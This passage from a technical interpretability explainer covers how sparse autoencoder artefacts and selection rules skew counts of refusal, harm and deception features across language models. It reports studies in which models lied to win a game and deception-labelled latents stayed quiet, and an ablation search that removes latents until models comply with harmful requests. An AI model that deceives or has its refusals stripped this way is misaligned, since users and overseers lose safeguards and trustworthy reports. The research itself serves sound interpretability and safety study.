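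They also tested ten everyday families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals. Mean absorption, which measures how much of a concept's representation other latents supply when the main ones fall short, ranged from 46% to 55% across three SAE designs. For the BatchTopK SAEs it was about 55%, compared with 25% for first letters, so spelling doesn't seem to be an unusually bad case. None of these tests covered refusal or deception, although *A is for Absorption* names deceptive behaviour as an area where missed cases would matter.

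#### What a refusal latent with holes does to a count

In a hypothetical example, an SAE has a general refusal latent and three topic latents for weapons, malware and self-harm. A sample of text contains 1,000 refusals, 300 of them about these topics. Without absorption, the refusal latent fires on all 1,000. With absorption, it fires on only 700, and each topic latent's direction becomes an equal mix of its topic and refusal. How this changes the number of refusal features depends on the counting rule.

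| Rule for a refusal feature | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Its strongest examples are refusals of many kinds | 1 | 1 |
| It fires on at least 80% of refusals | 1 | 0 |
| Its direction has a similarity of at least 0.5 to the refusal direction | 1 | 4 |

Both columns use the same model and the same number of latents. The general latent's strongest examples would still look like refusals, so checking only those examples wouldn't reveal the refusals it misses. Testing it on known refusals about many topics would reveal them.

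### Narrow dictionaries merge concepts instead

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that SAEs with too few latents mix related concepts together, which the paper calls feature hedging. The pressure for sparsity causes absorption, whereas reconstruction error causes hedging.

Hedging can occur with the same frequencies as in the absorption example when the SAE has only one latent for both concepts. If the latent represents only the general concept, it misses the specific one on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it also includes a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one, the error is about 0.06 when the general concept appears alone and 0.53 when both appear. The average is then $0.20 \times 0.06 + 0.05 \times 0.53$, or about 0.038, so the mixed latent reconstructs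 the input better than the pure one.

Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these frequencies, and it learned almost exactly this mixture. Increasing the sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one. Hedging also occurred when the concepts were only correlated, but a strong enough penalty could then prevent it. When two concepts were negatively correlated, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other. The SAE learned the correlated concepts correctly when it had a latent for each.

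To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text without the extra latents. Old latents that contained parts of the concepts the new latents represent should lose those parts, so the researchers measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions.

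The tests covered SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it occurred at every width tested. In a separate test that added a single latent, the new latent fired on code that links a web page to its style sheet. The existing latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

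A narrow SAE might similarly mix refusal with apology, since models often apologize when they refuse. An analyst could count this mixed latent as one refusal feature, even though it also responds weakly to ordinary apologies. Adding a separate apology latent could make the refusal latent cleaner, but enlarging the dictionary further would increase the risk of absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also face this trade-off because their small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging.

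Hedging also makes it harder to compare models using SAEs of equal width. If a larger model represents more concepts, the same number of latents covers a smaller share of them, so its SAE could have more hedging than the smaller model's.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, the activations for month names form a ring, and Dalili and Mahdavi found that moving an activation around this ring changes which month the model predicts. They also identified 77 latents in an existing SAE that respond to month names. Counting each latent as a separate concept would count a single calendar concept dozens of times.

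A ring shows why this happens. Suppose an SAE must reconstruct every point on a ring of radius 1 with an error of at most 0.1, and only one latent can be active at a time. Each latent covers about 11.5 degrees, so the SAE needs 32 latents. If two latents could be active together, four would be enough for a perfect reconstruction, one for each compass direction.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result. It applies to a concept that occupies a $d$-dimensional space, under these assumptions:

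- The concept has at least two dimensions, and its instances fill at least a small cone of directions in that space. A concept with only a few fixed instances doesn't qualify, since one latent per instance would be enough.
- The SAE can use at most $k$ latents for each instance, where $k$ is smaller than $d$.
- The SAE must reconstruct every instance of size $t$ with an error no larger than $\varepsilon$, which must be small compared with the width of the cone.

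The required number of latents $N$ is then at least

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on $d$, $k$ and the width of the cone. If $k$ is at least $d$, the SAE needs only $d$ latents, provided that their values can be negative. The table shows the power in the formula for an error of one tenth of the instance's size.

| Dimensions of the concept | One latent at a time | Two latents at a time |
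|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | No splitting needed |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 100 |

These are growth factors rather than predicted counts, because $C$ is unknown. Dalili and Mahdavi describe the growth as exponential in the number of dimensions. Since $C$ also changes with the number of dimensions, the formula is most informative about what happens to a given concept as the acceptable error shrinks.

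The limit on active latents is the most important assumption. An SAE with an L0 of 60 could use several latents for one concept, but that would leave fewer for the other concepts on the same token. In a test on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that accounted for 90% of a concept's reconstruction. When they lowered L0 from 64 to 32, the count for a 16-dimensional concept rose from about 32 to 647, and the reconstruction got worse. The count for a four-dimensional concept stayed near eight.

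They also prove that splitting can lower the loss when the number of active latents isn't limited. If an SAE already has enough latents to reconstruct a concept perfectly, adding another that points between them still reduces the standard sparsity penalty, for the same reason that a "blue square" latent does. The proof assumes that latent values are ideal and that instances are spread evenly in all directions. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs or show that training will always reach the split solution.

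Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE from groups of six directions and applied sparsity to the groups. Mean absorption for the everyday families fell to about 24%, compared with 46% for the best ordinary design. Some of this improvement comes from scoring each group as one unit, but absorption rose to 43% with groups of two directions, which suggests that the additional dimensions also matter.

If a model represented harm as a continuous mix of severity, directness and intent, an SAE might need many latents to cover the possible mixtures. The evidence from months and weekdays doesn't show whether models represent harm or deception continuously.

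### Are split latents real features?

Researchers disagree about whether split latents correspond to features of the subject model. The conjecture of Bricken and colleagues implies that the finest features are the real ones. Till and others think that many fine latents are combinations produced by the pressure for sparsity. The example with four harm topics and three ways of asking shows what this means for a count:

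| View | Units in the model | How to count |
|---|---|---|
| The finest features are real | 12 combinations | Use a large dictionary, because small ones undercount |
| Many fine latents are combinations | 7 simpler concepts | Break combinations into parts before counting |
| Some concepts have several dimensions | Perhaps 2: topic and way of asking | Count each group of related latents once |

Some fine latents reflect real distinctions. The base64 latents, for example, separate letters from digits, a difference that the model uses to predict the next token.

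Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two latents. This held across a wide range of penalty weights, and more training data wouldn't have changed it. The loss can therefore reward splitting even when there is no finer structure to find, so a split latent is weak evidence that the model makes the same distinction.

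Shi and colleagues also describe a case in GPT-2 Small where an SAE spread information about a name's position in a sentence over at least ten latents, even though the position has only two possible values. The latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no clear meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different roles in the model.

The meta-SAE results fit both of the first two views. An Einstein latent could be a combination, found only in the SAE, of the model's features for scientists and Germany, or the model could have a real Einstein feature that lies close to those two. In both cases, a meta-SAE would break the latent into scientist and Germany parts.

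If the direction for "weapons in a story" is exactly the sum of the directions for "weapons" and "story", replacing the combined latent with two separate ones leaves the activation unchanged. No experiment on the model at that layer could then tell the two descriptions apart, so there would be no reason to count the combination as an extra concept. If something remains after subtracting the two directions, researchers can remove that remainder from the activation and see whether the model's answers change. A change would be evidence that the model represents the combination separately.

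Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which works best for the task. For a safety count, this means choosing the level of detail before looking at the totals. A researcher who wants to know how many harm topics a model distinguishes should count four in this example, even if the dictionary has 12 latents for them.

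## Deciding which features count as harm, deception or refusal features

With the level of detail settled, the analyst still needs a rule for which latents go into the total. Published studies mostly use one of four:

- Search the latents' text labels for words such as "deception" or "refusal".
- Give each label to a language model and ask whether it relates to safety.
- Rank latents by how differently they activate on harmful and harmless text, and keep those at the top.
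- Remove or amplify latents, and keep those that change the subject model's behaviour.

These rules give different results when a latent splits. In an invented example, a small dictionary has one refusal latent, with a value of 2 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one, so its mean activation differs by 2 between the two sets. In a larger dictionary, five latents replace it, one for each topic that the model refuses to discuss. Each has a value of 2 on a fifth of the harmful prompts and 0 on all other prompts, so the difference is 0.4.

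| Rule for a refusal feature | One broad latent | Five topic latents |
|---|---|---|
| Its label mentions refusal | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Its difference in mean activation is at least 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Its difference in mean activation is at least 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| It has one of the five largest differences | 5 | 5 |
| Removing it alone stops at least half of the refusals | 1 | 0 |
| Amplifying it makes the model refuse a harmless request | 1 | Up to 5 |

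The count can rise, fall to zero or stay at five even though the subject model is the same. The label rule gives a range because an automatic label might mention only the topic, such as "weapons". The top-five rule returns five latents from either dictionary, but four of the five from the small dictionary have little to do with refusal.

### Selecting by label

A keyword search takes the least effort, but its results depend heavily on how the labelling model words its labels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post about the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, lists 22 safety-relevant latents that Anthropic published from the SAE with 1 million latents. A search for "deception" would find none of the 22, even though they include "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" and "Betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other".

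A language model can identify safety-related labels if it is given a definition of safety, but a broad definition raises the count. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model this way in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* to interpret the latents behind a new method of safety training. They took labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of automatically labelled latents, and asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, whether each one was related to AI safety. Their prompt lists eight kinds of safety-related feature, including violence, deception, bias and moral judgment, and allows for others. Their examples of latents that passed include "Governance and ethics in research" and "Legal considerations and regulations", which a study of harm or refusal would probably exclude. They don't report how many latents passed in total.

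Wang and colleagues warn that automatic labels tend to have high recall but poor precision. A label usually covers the text on which its latent fires, but also a lot of text on which it doesn't. For instance, a latent that fires only on refusals about malware might be labeled "refusals". If all five topic latents in the example got this label, the count would be five, and the labels would not show that the latents were split by topic.

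Labels can also be too narrow, because they usually describe a latent's strongest examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from a graph that fewer than 10% of the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent are about the bridge. A reply to the post suggests weighting activations by their strength, since removing strong ones does more damage to the subject model's predictions. Suppose a latent has a value of 30 on 10 relevant tokens and a value of 1 on 90 irrelevant ones. The relevant tokens account for 10% of its activations but 77% of its total activity. This latent would fail a "mostly relevant" rule if all activations counted equally, and pass if they were weighted by strength.

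#### Checking labels against people

People often disagree with automatic categories. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2025) assigned latents from Llama 3.1 8B to five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and false information. A latent belonged to a category if any prompt in that category activated it. Three annotators chose categories for 70 latents after reading each one's Neuronpedia label and strongest examples. The majority choice matched the activity-based categories only 13.42% of the time.

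The activity rule probably caused much of the low agreement. Prakash and colleagues also applied it to 23 randomly chosen latents, and 15 of them were active in all five categories. A single activation in hundreds of prompts is weak evidence that a latent is related to harm. We can't judge the accuracy of the Neuronpedia labels from the low agreement, because the annotators relied on them too.

An analyst can estimate the labelling errors by checking random samples of both the accepted and the rejected latents. Suppose a filter accepts 300 of 16,000 latents. A person checks 100 of the accepted ones and finds that 40 belong, then checks 500 of the rejected ones and finds one that the filter missed. The estimated total is

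$$300 \times 0.40 + 15{,}700 \times 0.002 \approx 151$$

The estimate of 31 missed latents is about half the number the filter accepted, and it is very uncertain. One miss in 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 1.1%, which would mean up to about 170 missed latents. The uncertainty is greater in a larger dictionary, because each miss in the sample then represents more rejected latents.

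#### Do "deception" latents fire when a model lies?

A latent with an accurate "deception" label may still not activate when the subject model itself lies. *The Secret Agenda* tested this with a game in which lying helped the model win. Latents labelled for deception rarely activated while models lied, and steering more than 100 of them failed to prevent the lying. In another test, about insider trading, activation patterns across unlabelled latents did distinguish deceptive answers from compliant ones.

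The SAEs therefore seem to have captured some information about deception that a search of the labels missed. This is a serious problem for using a count of "deception features" to measure how deceptive a model is. Such a count should include only latents that the analyst has tested both on cases where the model is known to be lying and on honest answers to similar questions. The problem matters less when counting how many kinds of deception a model distinguishes in text.

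### Ranking latents by their activity

Ranking by activity avoids labels, but it usually requires the analyst to decide how many latents to keep. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) kept the top five in *When Safety Speaks a Language*. They studied three language models in eight languages, using questions about hazardous uses of technology. For each question, three other language models voted on whether the subject model's answer was harmful. The researchers then recorded the latents' values on the last token of the question.

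They ranked latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer will be harmful. The sign of the difference in mean activation determined whether a latent counted as a harm feature or a harmless one. The dictionaries differed in size by a factor of seven:

| Subject model | Latents per layer | Layers | Harm features per layer and language |
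|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32,768 | 32 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 114,688 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 16,384 | 42 | 5 |

The last column would be the same for any three models. Counting repeats, the selections across all layers and languages total 1,280 for Llama, 1,120 for Qwen and 1,680 for Gemma, but these totals differ only because the models have different numbers of layers. In the early layers, the mutual information was close to zero in all three models, so the rule selected five "harm features" per layer even where there was almost no sign of harm to detect. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call the top five a coarse approximation of the full set. A fixed number is reasonable for their study, which compares where the selected latents are and how similar their directions are.

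Selecting a fixed proportion of latents makes the count grow with the dictionary. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by the absolute difference in mean activation between safe and unsafe responses, and their settings list a "top feature percentage" of 30%. Applied to a whole dictionary, that percentage would select about 4,900 latents at a width of 16,384 and about 19,700 at 65,536, even if the additional latents had nothing to do with safety.

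A threshold on the score lets the number of selected features vary, but splitting lowers the scores, and mutual information falls especially fast. In the refusal latent example, suppose half of the prompts are harmful. The broad latent is active on exactly those prompts, so its mutual information is 1 bit. Each topic latent is active on only a fifth of the harmful prompts, and its inactivity is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless, so its mutual information is only about 0.11 bits. With a threshold of 0.2 bits, we would count the broad latent but none of the five latents that replace it.

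#### What the ranking compares

The studies also compare different kinds of text, so their "safety features" would differ even with identical dictionaries. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared questions that led to harmful answers with questions that didn't. Prakash and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which could favour latents for the topics of the harmful requests. A latent for explosives might rank highly because it is active on requests about making bombs, even if it has no effect on refusal. Adding harmless prompts about explosives, such as questions about quarrying, would help distinguish latents for the topic from latents for harm.

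*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives an example of this problem. When Qwen3-1.7B can't answer a question, it either admits that it doesn't know or confidently gives a wrong answer, which Kazei calls confabulation. When Kazei compared wrong answers with correct ones, the highest-ranked latent responded to words about winning awards. It was active on 22% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones. The model did badly on questions about old film awards, so the latent indicated a difficult topic rather than confabulation.

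Kazei searched all 32,768 latents and found none that specifically marked confabulation. Ranking the latents by activity would still have produced a top five, which an analyst could have called "confabulation features". The SAE explained only half of the variance in the activations, so a confabulation signal may exist in the other half.

### Selecting by effect on behaviour

Researchers can show that a latent affects the subject model by removing or amplifying it, but not from its label or activity alone. But the effect depends on which other latents they change at the same time, and how strongly, which makes counting harder.

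#### Removing latents until the model stops refusing

Prakash and colleagues searched for latents whose removal makes a model comply with harmful requests. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs, and tested each of 861 harmful prompts as follows:

1. Find a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones.
2. In each layer after the first two, select the $K$ latents whose directions are closest to the refusal direction. Start with $K = 10$ and add ten at a time until removing them all makes the model comply.
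3. Test the selected latents in random blocks of five. Keep a block if removing it noticeably changes the probability that the answer starts with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Repeat this with three random seeds and keep only the latents that survive every time.

Combining the results for all prompts gave 2,538 different latents for Gemma and 110 for Llama. If these were counts of refusal features, Gemma, the smaller model, would have 23 times as many as Llama.

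The limits on $K$ are a simpler explanation. Prakash and colleagues allowed up to 200 latents per layer for Gemma but only ten for Llama, which produced degenerate text when they removed latents. The best refusal direction came from layer 16 in Gemma and layer 13 in Llama. If the search covered layer 3 up to those layers, it could select at most $14 \times 200 = 2{,}800$ latents in Gemma and $11 \times 10 = 110$ in Llama. Llama's total would then equal its maximum, and Gemma's would be 91% of its maximum.

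Other parts of the procedure affect the total. Testing more prompts can only add latents to the combined list. Testing latents in blocks of five can let in one that has no effect, because it shares a block with one that does. Repeating the test with different seeds makes this less likely. Removing the selected latents made Llama comply with 70% of the harmful prompts and Gemma with 33%, so the two lists differ in how much of the refusal behaviour they explain.

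The selected latents matter as a group. When the researchers removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active latents as a control, Llama gave no harmful answers and Gemma gave five. However, when they sorted Llama's 110 selected latents by label, only seven were about harm, violence or safety. Another 22 were about punctuation, and 59 fitted none of the categories. The count for Llama is therefore 110 by effect but seven by label.

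Counting only active latents would give yet another total, 33 for Llama instead of 110, because the other 77 were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. When the researchers removed only the active latents, many of the harmful answers turned back into refusals, probably because some inactive latents become active and take over when others are removed. Removing latents one at a time would miss this backup and could make each one look unimportant.

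Searching for further latents that interact with the first group raised the totals to 556 for Llama and 2,702 for Gemma. Llama's total grew fivefold, but the share of prompts with harmful answers fell from 70% to 57%, so a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. A better way to compare models would be to set a target, such as stopping half of all refusals, and find the smallest set of latents that reaches it in each model. Feature splitting would still make that set larger in a wider dictionary.

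#### Amplifying latents

Amplifying latents one at a time avoids the problem of backups, because even one fragment of a split latent may be enough to cause the behaviour. Kazei's study is an example of how much this can change a count. Kazei identified seven latents in Qwen3-1.7B associated with admitting ignorance, based on their activity and how well their directions matched a refusal direction. They covered different aspects of a polite refusal, such as hedging, formal language, apology and the opening word "As" (from "As of my knowledge cutoff").

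Kazei amplified the "As" latent on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. All 30 answers started like refusals when the push was about half as large as the activation itself. The apology latent had been active on 97% of the model's refusals, but amplifying it at the same strengths never made the model begin with "Sorry" or "Oops" in 60 attempts. At the higher strength, it made 13 of 30 answers begin with "There", another common refusal opening. Kazei didn't amplify the other five latents on their own.

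Seven latents are therefore associated with refusal, but only one has been shown to produce the usual opening. Whether that one counts as a refusal latent depends on what qualifies as a refusal. Only about 30% of the responses that began like refusals turned out to be refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, had much the same result. An analyst who checks only the first word would conclude that the latent controls refusal, but reading the whole response would lead them to conclude that it controls how the response starts.

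Very strong amplification can also change behaviour whatever the direction. Kazei tested three random directions as a control. At a strength above the size of the activation, one of them turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, but at lower strengths, random directions left almost all refusals unchanged. A rule based on amplification should therefore state the strength relative to the size of the activation and require a larger effect than random directions have at the same strength. It should also use enough random directions to estimate how often a latent would pass by chance.

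Some studies amplify many latents together. Wang and colleagues multiplied the activity of 50 safety latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B by 2.5, which lowered the toxicity score of the model's answers from 0.42 to 0.28. This is evidence that at least some of the 50 affect safety, but it doesn't justify counting all 50, since a few could account for the whole effect.

### Starting from a fixed list of concepts

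Alternatively, an analyst can list safety concepts first and then count how many have a dedicated latent in each model. Templeton and colleagues did this in their completeness test for cities, animals and other everyday categories. For safety, the list might include phishing, blackmail, flattery and refusing a request for medical advice. The analyst would run the same test sentences for each concept through both models and apply the same rule for what counts as a dedicated latent.

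Counting concepts from a list, instead of counting latents, prevents splitting from inflating the total. If a larger dictionary has ten latents for phishing, phishing still counts once, and the total can't exceed the length of the list. An analyst can also see which concepts account for a difference between two models. A result such as "both models have 14 of the 20 concepts, but only the second has blackmail" is easier to check than a count of 60 latents in one model and 85 in another.

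A latent should count as dedicated to a concept only if it fires on most text about that concept and rarely on other text. For example, the rule could require a latent to fire on at least 80% of new sentences about phishing and on no more than 5% of sentences about ordinary email. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a simple version of the first test, searching a large body of text for the concept's exact name and checking how often the latent is active there. Both tests need sentences that weren't used to choose the latent, because otherwise a larger dictionary will do better partly because it has more latents to choose from.

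The post also roughly compares safety concepts in two dictionaries. Its author took the 22 published latents from Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE with 1 million latents and looked for related ones among those published from the SAE with 34 million. Seven had a counterpart, including the latents for biological weapons and terrorist attacks. The other 15 didn't, including the latents for phishing, betrayal and enriching nuclear material. The author concluded that SAEs don't reliably find the same features, even when the dictionary is much larger.

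That conclusion is stronger than the tally supports. A reply points out that Anthropic's published lists aren't exhaustive, and its writer was 80% confident that the larger SAE had counterparts for at least some of the missing concepts. The matches are also loose, since the tally pairs "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with a latent for people fooling or tricking others. Someone with access to both SAEs would have to run sentences about all 22 concepts through them to settle the question.

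The wording of the list can matter as much as the model. Suppose one analyst lists "lying", "cheating" and "fraud", while another lists "pretending to be less capable in a test" and "hiding a message in harmless text". Both lists are about deception, but the second list's concepts are much rarer in ordinary text. Since a dictionary tends to have latents only for concepts that appear often enough, the same SAE could cover most of the first list and almost none of the second. The SAE's training text matters too. Another reply to the post describes an SAE trained only on chess data, whose latents were all about chess.

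With a larger dictionary, narrow concepts such as phishing are also more likely to gain their own latents, while a broad concept such as refusal might lose its latent to splitting or absorption. If the list mixes both kinds, these gains and losses could cancel out, leaving the total unchanged even though the answers for individual concepts change. It is therefore better to score broad and narrow concepts separately, and to estimate how often each concept occurs in the SAE's training text before comparing the models.

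## Matching the dictionaries of two models

A good counting rule can still mislead if the two dictionaries aren't comparable. Suppose an analyst fits SAEs of different widths to two copies of one model, and the same rule finds 40 safety latents at a width of 16,384 and 110 at 65,536. The wider SAE has 2.75 times as many safety latents, but they make up a smaller share of its dictionary (0.17% compared with 0.24%), even though the models are the same.

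### A gap between Gemma and Llama

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran into this problem when they compared latents from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They were studying attention, which moves information from one token to another, rather than safety. Each layer splits this work among parallel parts called heads. They used only the weights to calculate how much attention each latent would direct to every latent in the same dictionary. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten latents.

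On average across layers, 53.82% of Gemma's latents were query specialists, compared with 9.75% of Llama's. In both models, removing a specialist changed the next layer's attention far more than removing a comparable latent, so the label seems to identify something real in each. However, Llama's dictionaries had twice as many latents per layer as Gemma's (32,768 versus 16,384). In an appendix, Liu and Deng suggest several ways the larger dictionary could have lowered Llama's percentage.

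If both models had the same number of specialists, the percentage in the larger dictionary would be half as high. The difference in dictionary size can't explain the whole gap, because the percentages correspond to fewer specialists per layer in Llama (about 3,200) than in Gemma (about 8,800).

A latent in the larger dictionary also divides its attention among twice as many others. Suppose ten others receive 95% of a latent's attention in a dictionary of 16,384. If doubling the dictionary doubles the attention that goes elsewhere, their share falls to about 90%. Using a 90% threshold for Llama roughly corrects for this and raises its total to about 3,800 per layer, but Gemma's total is still more than twice as high.

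Liu and Deng also suggest feature splitting as a cause of weaker attention scores, since two latents that divide a direction between them each carry only part of it. Their derivation treats the parts as shorter copies of the original direction and leaves out normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length. But their experiments normalized each latent, so a shorter copy would have got the same score as the original. Splitting could still weaken the scores if the new latents pointed in different directions, which the paper doesn't test.

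Besides width, the dictionaries differ in how closely a latent's encoder and decoder weights align. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.8 in Gemma's SAEs and much lower in Llama's. *Gemma Scope* includes an SAE with 32,768 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, so it should be possible to repeat the comparison at equal width in at least one layer.

### What each matching rule holds fixed

An analyst can match two dictionaries in several ways, and each leaves something free to vary.

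| Matching rule | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width | Number of latents | Alive latents; share of the variance explained |
| Equal ratio of width to activation size | Latents per dimension | Concepts per dimension; share of the variance explained |
| Equal L0 | Latents active on an average token | How much of the token's content they cover |
| Equal reconstruction loss | Share of the variance left unexplained | Width, L0 and which concepts are missing |
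| Equal loss recovered | Share of predictive performance preserved | Width, L0 and reconstruction loss |
| Equal training text and relative layer | How often concepts appear; approximate depth | What each model computes at that depth; all of the above |

#### Width and activation size

Equal width is the easiest rule to apply to public SAEs. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatic labels still fit when the same content appears in another language, script or wording. It uses SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Its main result holds for all three models, and for the largest it is also robust to changes in width and L0. A count of safety features would need the same check of width and L0 on every model.

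Dictionaries of equal width can have different numbers of alive latents. In the GPT-4 SAE from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, only 7% of the latents are dead, compared with about 65% in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. An analyst should use the same test for dead latents in both models. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) called a latent dead if it didn't fire in 500,000 tokens, while the GPT-4 study used 10 million. A latent that fires about once in a million tokens has a 60% chance of being counted as dead in the smaller sample and almost no chance in the larger one.

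Larger models usually have activations with more dimensions, so some analysts may keep the ratio of dictionary width to activation dimensions the same. At a ratio of 8, GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, gets 6,144 latents, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096, gets 32,768. This would be fair if the number of concepts a model represents grew in proportion to the number of dimensions. Superposition gives no reason to expect that, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows much faster than the number of dimensions, and a model may use any share of those directions.

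#### L0

Two dictionaries of the same width can differ widely in L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses SAEs with an L0 between 10 and 20. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the "canonical" Gemma Scope SAEs, with an average L0 close to 100. Since splitting and absorption both tend to increase as L0 falls, counts from the two sets wouldn't be comparable even at the same width.

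Matches on L0 are often approximate. The same study had to choose its transcoders for Gemma 2 2B by hand, and their L0 ranged from 70 to 115 in the first ten layers. L0 could therefore differ by a factor of 1.6 between two of these layers.

Using the same L0 for both models also assumes that they represent about the same number of concepts on a typical token. If the larger model represents more, its SAE must leave some out or combine several into one latent, and combining them encourages splitting. The same L0 is also a smaller share of the activation dimension in a model with larger activations, and this share can affect the results. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that with an L0 of 512 in GPT-2 Small, two-thirds of the activation dimension, latents fired very often and the usual benefits of a larger L0 disappeared.

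#### Reconstruction loss

Equal reconstruction loss doesn't determine the width, because the error also depends on L0. For GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted this law to the error of TopK SAEs with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

With $k = 128$ and 16,384 latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.43. With $k = 32$, an SAE would need roughly 100,000 latents to reach the same error. Two SAEs for the same model can therefore have equal error even though one is about six times as wide, so an analyst who matches error should also fix L0.

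Even then, the comparison is somewhat uneven. According to the paper, a wider SAE can reach a given error more easily because choosing the active latents from a larger set conveys more information. Identifying one latent takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536. With 60 active latents, the wider SAE can convey up to about 120 more bits per token, not counting the information in how strongly each latent fires.

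Rare safety concepts also have almost no effect on average reconstruction error. If a concept accounts for a tenth of the variance on one token in a million, an SAE that misses it completely leaves an extra 0.00001% of the total variance unexplained. Two SAEs could have nearly the same error even if only one has a latent for blackmail.

#### Loss recovered

Loss recovered is a better guide to whether an SAE preserves the information that the subject model uses for its predictions, but its percentages make SAEs look better than they are. The measure uses replacing the activations with zeros as its baseline, which damages predictions so badly that almost any reasonable SAE scores well by comparison. Substituting the GPT-4 SAE's output for the model's activations recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

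The same percentage can also correspond to different increases in prediction loss. In an invented example, model A has a loss of 3.0 normally and 10.0 with zeros, while model B has 2.0 and 12.0. If each model's dictionary recovers 98% of the gap between its two losses, A's loss rises by 0.14 and B's by 0.20. An analyst should therefore report the increase alongside the percentage.

Different training methods can produce very different dictionaries even when predictive performance is similar. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, all starting with 46,080 latents. The first was trained the usual way, to reconstruct the layer's activations. The second, an end-to-end SAE, was trained to preserve GPT-2 Small's predictions. The third was trained to preserve the predictions and also reconstruct the activations of later layers.

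| Training objective | Rise in prediction loss | L0 | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct this layer | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Preserve predictions (end-to-end) | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| Preserve predictions and later layers | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

If these SAEs belonged to different models, they would count as roughly equivalent when matched by prediction loss, even though one has 73% more alive latents than another. The ordinary SAE's latents were also closer to their nearest neighbours, which Braun and colleagues take as a sign of more splitting. Raising the learning rate also reduced the number of alive latents and, up to a point, had little effect on the trade-off between L0 and prediction loss.

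Both models should have the same kind of dictionary, trained in the same way. Using SAEs for one model and transcoders for the other, for example, would undermine the comparison. *Gemma Scope* reports that its transcoders damaged the subject model's predictions more than its SAEs did at the same L0.

#### Training text and relative layer

Training both SAEs on the same text means that each concept appears equally often, but if their widths differ, the wider one may be less fully trained. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the SAE's width, so an SAE four times as wide would need about 2.5 times as many tokens.

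Models also have different numbers of layers, so analysts usually compare layers at the same relative depth. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used a layer five-sixths of the way through each model in the GPT-4 family. This approach makes most sense for models with a similar design. Liu and Deng found that the latents in Gemma's middle layers were the least likely to favour a coherent group of output words. Llama instead had latents tied to input words in its earlier layers and to output words in its later ones. Layers at the same relative depth may therefore have different functions in the two families.

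### Larger models need larger dictionaries

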